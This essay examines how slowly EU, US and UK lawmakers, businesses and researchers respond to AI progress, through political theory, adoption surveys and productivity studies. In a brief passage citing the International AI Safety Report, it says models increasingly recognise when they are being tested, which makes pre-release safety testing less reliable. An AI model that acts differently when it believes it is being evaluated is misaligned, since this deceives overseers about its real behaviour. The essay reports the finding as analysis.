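The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, but a large language model has no single use. Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the draft did not define general-purpose AI.

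EU ministers noticed the gap in the proposed AI Act within 20 months. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) summarises their version, which applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. ChatGPT had launched only six days before ministers agreed this version, so officials had almost certainly drafted these provisions before they knew how much attention it would attract. But ministers left the harder question of how the requirements would apply to separate legislation, which would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

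In November 2023, negotiators were still arguing over how the EU AI Act should treat general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, and companies lobbied to keep the models out of the Act. The deal reached in December included binding duties. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. For models that were on the market before August 2025, makers have until August 2027 to comply.

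The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, but the unit responsible had only 36 staff, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

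The office used its powers within a month. In late August it sent formal questions about safety and security to some leading developers, and questions about training data to more than 30 other companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

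### What nine doublings show

One of METR's estimates is that AI time horizons double every 207 days. At that rate, the period from proposal to enforcement covers about nine doublings:

1,929 / 207 ≈ 9.3, and 2^9.3 ≈ 640

If the best model could do one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the Act, the best model by the time the Commission could fine anyone would do tasks of more than ten hours. Actual growth was probably faster, since METR's estimates of task length rose 180-fold, or about seven and a half doublings, in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

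The figure depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. The ministers' version of December 2022 was the first to cover general-purpose AI, and the duties began 970 days later, in August 2025, which is fewer than five doublings. The Act was also not slow by European standards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took 2,312 days from proposal to application, over a year longer than the Act.

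A rule also doesn't become obsolete just because models can work on longer tasks. A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities can apply equally well to a model that works for a minute and one that works for a week, although a list of high-risk uses may go out of date. Moving faster might also have given the EU a worse law. If it had passed the Commission's draft unchanged in 2022, its AI law would have had no provisions specific to general-purpose models.

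Governments also have to wait for evidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Evidence about the risks emerged much more slowly. AI capabilities can therefore change substantially during a one-year policy cycle, such as a budget, while officials are still waiting for evidence that faster parliamentary procedure would not provide. The report adds that safety testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often recognise that they are being tested. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law.

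### Veto points

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains slow lawmaking in terms that do not depend on technology. Laws are generally harder to change when more people and bodies must consent and when they want different things.

Suppose that AI laws range from 0, meaning no rules, to 10, the strictest possible, and that there is currently no law. Each veto player *i* has a preferred strictness *x*<sub>i</sub> and votes for whichever option is closer to it. A player will then accept any law up to 2*x*<sub>i</sub>, because a stricter one would be further from its preference than no law at all. The strictest law that can pass is

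2 × min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>)

If the most reluctant player prefers a strictness of 1, no law stricter than 2 can pass, even if everyone else wants 8. Adding another player who wants 5 doesn't change that limit, so counting veto points can mislead. If one player wants no rules, no law can pass.

This fits the final negotiations over the AI Act. Under the EU's voting rules, France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the Act if any fourth country had joined them, so their objections to binding duties carried a lot of weight.

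The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, is a better test because the same bodies had to approve it. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That took 250 days, compared with 1,198 days for the original Act.

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows what the Omnibus postponed:

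| Duties for high-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Tsebelis's theory can explain the difference in speed. The number of veto players had not changed, but this time they wanted similar things and disliked what would happen if they failed to agree. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first duties were due to apply. Without it, those duties would have applied before the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were ready.

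The official reasons for the postponement were that these standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The postponement was deliberate, but slow work elsewhere had made it necessary. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on whether the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Late standards therefore can't delay the law automatically, but if they are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone the rules again.

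The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence that the EU retreated on frontier AI. Most of the duties it postponed concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and would matter whether or not AGI is near.

### The United States: Congress and the states

A federal law needs approval from the House of Representatives, the Senate and normally the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September of that year President Trump opposed restrictions on AI companies, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought the companies could regulate themselves. In the Senate, the Republican leader was working on a bill with a Democrat, but Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the commerce committee, opposed a light-touch approach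 to regulation.

The broadest bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among Democrats and safety campaigners. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

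A US president can act faster than Congress by signing an executive order, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The states have done more than Congress. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. This roughly fits Tsebelis's theory, since the same governor accepted a bill that required less. However, Newsom had commissioned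 an expert report in the meantime, which may have changed his mind.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI, SB 315. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so fewer actors can block a bill than in Washington, and their positions are closer together. But if Congress passed a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's, it could first suspend much of this state legislation.

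### Britain had few veto points and passed no law

Britain is the hardest case for Tsebelis's explanation. The Labour Party won a majority of more than 150 seats in July 2024, and a British government with such a majority can pass almost any bill it wants. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said Labour would put the voluntary codes on a legal footing and make companies release their safety data.

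By December 2025 the UK still had no AI bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which supported the government's promise of regulation, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". More than 100 parliamentarians were calling for stricter rules at the time. The technology department replied that the existing framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

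One competing priority was getting businesses to use AI. In a speech at the AI Adoption Summit, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised legislation for an "AI Growth Lab" as part of a plan to remove regulatory barriers (Kendall, 2026). The government's AI update in September listed no bill on frontier models.

At the Labour Party conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had recently joined the Cabinet, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue developers who train on unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid building the model.

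On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill and said it would look at how to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

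The British government could most easily have passed a frontier AI law but didn't introduce one, while the EU passed one despite having 27 member states. Veto points can explain why governments fail to do what they want, but British ministers seem to have had other priorities. Because they gave reasons, this looks more like deliberate delay than inertia, though a reason first given two years after a promise may not be the original one.

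### Short bursts of attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that political delay depends on what politicians pay attention to. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that stay stable for long periods and then change quickly.

Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once. They leave the rest to specialists, such as officials, committees and the companies concerned, who make small adjustments. Occasionally an event changes how the public sees a subject. Politicians who don't usually deal with it then take it up, their interest attracts the press, and the coverage attracts more politicians. Policy may change a great deal before attention moves elsewhere. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in the US federal budget, where yearly spending changes included more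 tiny and huge ones, and fewer in between, than a bell curve would.

The year after ChatGPT's launch looks like one of these bursts. Britain set up its institute and held the first international AI safety summit, Biden signed his order, China brought in its rules and the EU reached its deal. Labour made its promise in June 2024, about six months after the EU deal. It took office the next month, when attention was moving to economic growth, so the theory can explain why a government with a large majority did not pursue the subject.

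Baumgartner and Jones's theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because it doesn't specify which events will start a burst of change or how long the burst will last. The EU had another reason to hurry, since it needed to finish the Act before the European elections of June 2024. Britain has also been active in periods without major change. Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, describe nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", which they say left Britain with fragmented institutions. A country can constantly launch initiatives without making the large change its politicians say they want.

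### Why an institute was quicker than a law

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute now employs over 100 technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The equivalent American body has about an eighth of the institute's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

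Ministers could create the institute inside an existing department, without a new Act of Parliament. Nobody had to agree on a legal definition of a frontier model or decide what fines courts would uphold. The institute placed no duties on companies, so they had little reason to oppose it, and they could gain from its advice. Because it was new, it also had no old procedures to dismantle, which is an advantage under Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia. If it had failed, ministers could have closed it easily.

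The institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But it had no legal right to that access. The Trump administration later barred foreign testing bodies from examining such models, and the institute had only recently resumed testing when Narayan spoke in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though it might not have overcome an American ban.

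Gary Marchant, a law professor, finds a similar trade-off in voluntary rules, or "soft law". In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he described a collection of 634 such programmes on AI. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. He still thinks soft law is the best available choice because legislation can take so long. Fifteen years after he took part in debates about regulating nanotechnology, the United States had no law specific to it. He recommends backing voluntary rules with indirect penalties, such as leading journals' refusal to publish stem-cell research that breaks agreed standards.

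In his speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a government has to build expert institutions as well as pass laws. However, those inspectors had a new Factory Act to enforce, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent law. The EU has a detailed law, but the unit that enforces it on the most powerful models has only 36 people.

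### Does law really lag behind technology?

In September 2026 Bill Gates told Reuters that governments were "way behind" on AI (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies how science and law shape each other, objects to this kind of description. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an article about gene editing written with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, she criticised the belief that science naturally moves first and the law has to catch up.

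She objects that "law lags technology" presents a choice as a fact of nature. Governments fund research, grant patents, enforce contracts and decide who pays for damage, so technology doesn't develop outside the law. Letting a company sell a product without special rules is also a decision, one that benefits some people while others bear the risk, and calling it a lag makes it harder to see who decided.

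The Omnibus is a useful test of this argument because it delayed some AI rules and introduced another quickly. It banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban started applying on 2 December 2026. That was 378 days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which also postponed duties for hiring software by 16 months. The speed of AI progress can't explain the difference, since the same institutions made both decisions in the same law. But the ban was easier to write, because it covers one practice that few people defend and doesn't need technical standards before it can apply.

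Other parts of the record also support Jasanoff. Legislators chose the AI Act's two-year wait before enforcement. Trump opposes federal restrictions on principle, and British ministers prioritized other bills. Existing law, such as copyright, already affects frontier AI even where no AI law exists. But according to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, the British government still had no settled view on whether companies may train models on copyrighted work, so the delay there also came from politicians.

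Her argument works less well for the Commission's 2021 draft. Nobody seems to have decided to leave general-purpose models unregulated. The Commission wrote rules for the AI it knew, and the technology changed while ministers were still discussing them. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, even though the law depended on them. "Lag" is a fair description of both cases. The word seems to fit delays in noticing a problem or carrying out a policy better than delays in deciding, which governments often chose.

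Emborg argues that a government can address the pacing problem by making rules faster or by slowing the technology down. Making rules faster reduces democratic control. For example, Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses without another law, which would have removed some veto points but given elected bodies less say. Critics object that slowing the technology is impossible, a view that Emborg says AI companies have encouraged in their lobbying. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause one kind of training for two weeks was a small step, but it showed that AI developers can change the technology's pace.

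## How quickly have companies responded?

Companies can respond to AI without waiting for legislation, and by November 2026 a quarter of American businesses were using it. Far fewer had changed how they work, and most companies in the main surveys reported no effect on profit or productivity. The companies that build frontier models are planning for AGI, but they can still be slow to deal with the problems their models cause. OpenAI's AI systems gained access to an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the company didn't notice until August and didn't tell the government until September.

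### How many companies use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. It has changed the question twice, so the answers form three separate series. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives figures for the oldest question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the bureau's data from the consultancy Kent Applied, gives figures for the newer questions.

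| What the question asked about | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

The new question explains most of the jump in November 2025, because a firm that used AI only for bookkeeping or recruitment could now say yes. The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". "Do not know" answers then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share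 using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so the small fall in the headline figure probably doesn't reflect a real decline in use.

While the survey's wording stayed the same, the share of firms using AI grew by about two-fifths in 11 months. On METR's slowest estimate, AI time horizons would have tripled over the same period. Firms therefore seem to have taken up AI more slowly than it improved, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because a share can't exceed 100%.

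Most American firms are very small, and small firms use AI less, which lowers the average adoption rate. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 23 per cent of those with one to four. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 per cent when it weighted firms by employment. The figure is higher still in a survey of individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may have started before their employers had any policy on it.

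Firms don't seem to be adopting AI more slowly than they intend to. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms overestimated how much they would use AI. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. This is some evidence against inertia in carrying out decisions, at least for the easy step of starting to use AI. It doesn't rule out inertia in noticing or believing, because a firm that had never thought seriously about AI could also correctly predict that it wouldn't use any.

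### Use without profit

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about how their organisations use AI, including agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit also stayed the same, at 37 per cent. Only 6 per cent said that AI contributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit and had brought significant value.

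Other surveys find even less effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of an hour and a half a week, so they may not have been well placed to judge.

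Companies that use AI spend very different amounts on it. Ramp, a financial company, analyses payments by its business customers in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The top 1 per cent of spenders paid a median of $10,200 per employee in October, while the median firm paid about $16. The top spenders were mostly in technology, finance and technical services. Both kinds of firm would tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, although the median firm might have bought only a few chatbot subscriptions.

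Tinkoff and colleagues think companies profit when they redesign their work around AI. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6 per cent of respondents had fundamentally redesigned some workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Yet 60 per cent of all respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the coming year. This fits Gilbert's finding that newspapers spent heavily on the internet but kept their old routines. However, the successful group contains only 92 respondents, and McKinsey, which sells advice on redesigning work, picked them by their results. A company that makes money from AI can more easily afford to redesign its work, so the profit may have come first.

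Some organisations deliberately limit their use of AI. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, interviewed 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations. Individual staff used AI, but scattered data, a lack of expertise and inertia kept it from becoming routine. The interviewees also gave neutrality and the trust of local communities as reasons to restrict or reject AI. These organisations are not companies, but a bank or a private hospital could have similar reasons, and an adoption survey would not distinguish its refusal from neglect.

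### Why more code has not meant much more software

Programmers have adopted AI further than most workers, so their experience shows what can happen once a company's staff are using the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are batches of changed code submitted for others to check and merge. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

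The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. Engineers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they began using AI, kept improving with practice, and reached double their old rate after roughly nine months of use. The gains came mainly in newer parts of the company's code and hardly at all in the oldest parts.

The extra code doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Engineers did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards, so the lighter review did no visible harm during the study. But each engineer chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain, and a count of pull requests doesn't show whether customers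 got anything useful.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether developers who write more code with AI also release more software. It combines records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with data on their use of AI. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent with the addition of interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI produced only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but people didn't download more apps overall.

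Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak-link problem, in which the steps that people still do hold back the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such a process, with the two kinds of work given equal weight for simplicity, output is

*Y* = (½ *C*^−3 + ½ *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

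where *C* is the amount of AI-assisted coding and *H* is the amount of human work, such as deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If *C* rises by 180 per cent and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If *C* became infinite, output would still rise by only 26 per cent. Under these assumptions, a company that wants more software should now improve the human steps, because better coding tools will add almost nothing.

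Even perfect software production wouldn't guarantee more sales, since demand for new apps is limited. Download figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had built something with coding agents instead of buying it. The benefit may therefore be larger than app store figures indicate.

### Factory electrification

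The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were then puzzled that companies had bought so many computers without becoming much more productive. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

| Date | American electrification |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison opens a central power station in New York |
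| 1899 | Electric motors provide less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories |
| About 1920 | Electric motors provide roughly half |
| 1920s | Manufacturing productivity grows much faster |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They saved some money on power but kept the same shafts, belts and building.

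The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They no longer needed the shafts, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also put up cheaper single-storey buildings with better light, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. To get these gains, an owner had to redesign the factory, and engineers and architects first had to learn how.

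A factory owner could have good reasons, other than inertia, to delay electrification. A steam-powered mill in good condition was still worth running, and power from central stations became cheap only gradually. Fast-growing industries electrified sooner because they were building new factories anyway. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. Edison had opened his power station some 40 years earlier.

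The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this pattern, since its engineers gained most in newer code. But David warned against taking the comparison with electricity too far. A company can start using a new AI model without putting up a building, and the supplier can improve the model overnight. Electrification is good evidence that redesign can take longer than adoption, but it gives little reason to expect that redesign will take 40 years with AI.

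### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a major new technology has to invest in things like new procedures, training and reorganised data, which its accounts mostly don't record as assets. While it builds these intangible assets, it seems less productive than it is. Later the assets help it produce more, and its productivity seems to grow faster than it does. Plotted over time, measured productivity relative to true productivity first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

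Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The company then has ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, and the remaining 90 make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten workers were building something valuable. The next year all 100 work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 per cent, but part of that gain is a return on the redesign work, which the previous year's output didn't include.

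For a whole economy, a simplified version of the error is

measured growth − true growth ≈ *s*<sub>K</sub> *g*<sub>K</sub> − *s*<sub>I</sub> *g*<sub>I</sub>

Here *g*<sub>K</sub> is the growth rate of the stock of intangible assets and *g*<sub>I</sub> is the growth rate of yearly investment in them. The weights *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> are the income that the stock earns and the value of the investment, each as a share of output. At first companies have almost no stock but are increasing their investment quickly, so the error is negative. When investment levels off, *g*<sub>I</sub> falls to about zero while the stock is still growing, so the error becomes positive.

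Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure if the intangible assets that went with computers and software were counted. Such estimates are uncertain because the size of these assets is inferred partly from companies' stock market values. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, tested the idea more directly and found that American manufacturers tended to become less productive soon after adopting AI, though some later grew strongly. Older firms lost more in the short run, as theories of structural inertia predict.

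The J-curve, an early dip in productivity followed by a recovery, may explain why so few companies have yet profited from AI. Disappointing results don't confirm it, because productivity also dips when a company wastes money on a useless technology. Researchers can tell the two apart only by waiting to see whether productivity recovers, or by checking whether companies that redesigned their work do better than similar companies that bought the same tools and changed nothing.

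### Does slow adoption limit AI's effects?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products and adopting them, and argue that the first can be very fast while the others take much longer. In medicine, for example, where mistakes are dangerous, a hospital has to find out how a tool performs with its own patients, which a benchmark doesn't measure. It also takes time for people to change their habits and for organisations and laws to adapt.

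If this is right, a labour ministry has a long time to prepare even if OpenAI meets its research target in 2028. Expert forecasts also distinguish ability from economic deployment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey question about the full automation of labour requires both, which may explain part of the 69-year gap between the two median dates. But the experts' later date is unstable, as it was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

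The main reply is that AI might speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a better one might plan the reorganisation and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI system that could do a whole office job might need little reorganisation at all, because a company could give it work as it would a new employee. If established companies still moved slowly, new ones could take their customers.

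The evidence on programming supports some of this reply. Human review became a bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied, but within months automated tools were doing most of the reviewing. In the formula above, the limit on output would disappear if AI also took over the work people do in *H*. But software should be the easiest case, because programmers understand the tools and their product is digital. Even so, a company with unlimited access needed ten months to double one measure of output, and even the most advanced agents in Demirer and colleagues' data led to only 30 per cent more releases.

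So the disagreement is largely about the steps that people still do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people doing many of them because AI is unreliable, somebody has to be liable for mistakes, or the law requires it. Better models could remove the first reason fairly quickly, but not necessarily the others.

The slow-diffusion argument also applies less to some kinds of risk. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for the rest of the economy. AI development could then speed up while most firms were still running pilots. A ministry that tracked only business adoption would be late to notice the acceleration.

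### The companies that build AI

OpenAI has a dated research target, a budget and tests, so it has evidently noticed, and believes, that AGI may be near. But a company can prepare to build a technology faster than it prepares to control it. There are some signs of this in how developers check their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, and it fell below 30 per cent among the heaviest users of AI agents, termed "fleet operators" in the study.

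These figures don't prove that AI caused people to review less. The 8-point gap disappears after adjusting for how much each person contributes, and the fleet operators' review rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use. A company may also have good automated checks. But if AI is helping to write the next AI system, it matters whether anyone at the company still understands the code, and fewer people now seem to be reading it.

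The Medicare case shows a different kind of delay. In June 2026, OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September, and admitted in October that it had responded poorly.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | June to August | 1 to 3 months |
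| From discovery to notice | August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| **From access to notice** | June to 10 September | 72 to 101 days |

The first delay happened because OpenAI didn't notice the incident, though it was responsible for monitoring its own systems. During the second delay, it already knew. It could have sent a short warning and added the details later, though it may have wanted to find out exactly what had happened before alarming a government, and an early report can be wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator once it knows about a breach of personal data. That rule may not have covered this incident, but it shows that lawmakers consider a much faster first notice practical.

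OpenAI had already acted quickly in July, when it shut down its training service, but the compromised systems in that case were its own. In the Medicare portal case, reporting would embarrass OpenAI, while the Australian government needed the information to check its systems and protect their users. Officials who fear blame for a false alarm have a similar reason to keep quiet.

The delay may also have been nobody's fault. Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that old organisations respond slowly because they have firm routines, but a young, fast-growing company may be slow because it lacks a routine for this kind of event. If nobody at OpenAI knew whose job it was to call a foreign government, or what they were allowed to disclose, the message could have waited while people worked it out. OpenAI's internal records would show whether the delay came from missing procedures or from a decision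 to wait. The dates and OpenAI's admission that it responded poorly are consistent with either.

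## How quickly have research institutions responded?

By the time academic research on AI appears, newer models have usually replaced the ones it describes. This does little harm when the finding would hold for any model, but an official who asks what AI can do now, or when AI researchers expect AGI, may get an answer that is a year or two out of date. Some of the delay comes from publishing, and some from tests that stop being useful before anyone has replaced them. Experts may also be slow to change their minds, though this is harder to establish.

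### A survey that took 21 months

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to find researchers to invite.

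The researchers answered the survey when OpenAI's o1 was new and METR put its time horizon at 40 minutes. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about a working week. The survey therefore can't show what researchers think now, but it can still show how opinion moved between 2023 and 2024 and how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions.

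The delay affected at least one policy study. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues relied on the 2023 survey as the most recent large one and cited its median date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047. By then AI Impacts had held newer answers, with a median of 2042, for over a year. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had also risen from 5 to 10 per cent.

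It isn't clear why AI Impacts took so long. In October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* (2025) still listed the results as "coming soon". The method doesn't require such a delay, since AI Impacts carried out its 2023 survey in October and posted the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), on 5 January 2024. Slow journals do little damage when researchers post their work first. A journal published that paper in October 2025, after people had been citing the preprint for 21 months. *Nature* published Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of expert-level questions, in 2026, about a year after its preprint (*Quo Vadis?*, 2026, footnote).

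Other expert panels have reported sooner. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel that answers questions every month. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

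| Panel | Answers collected | Results public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third survey | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |
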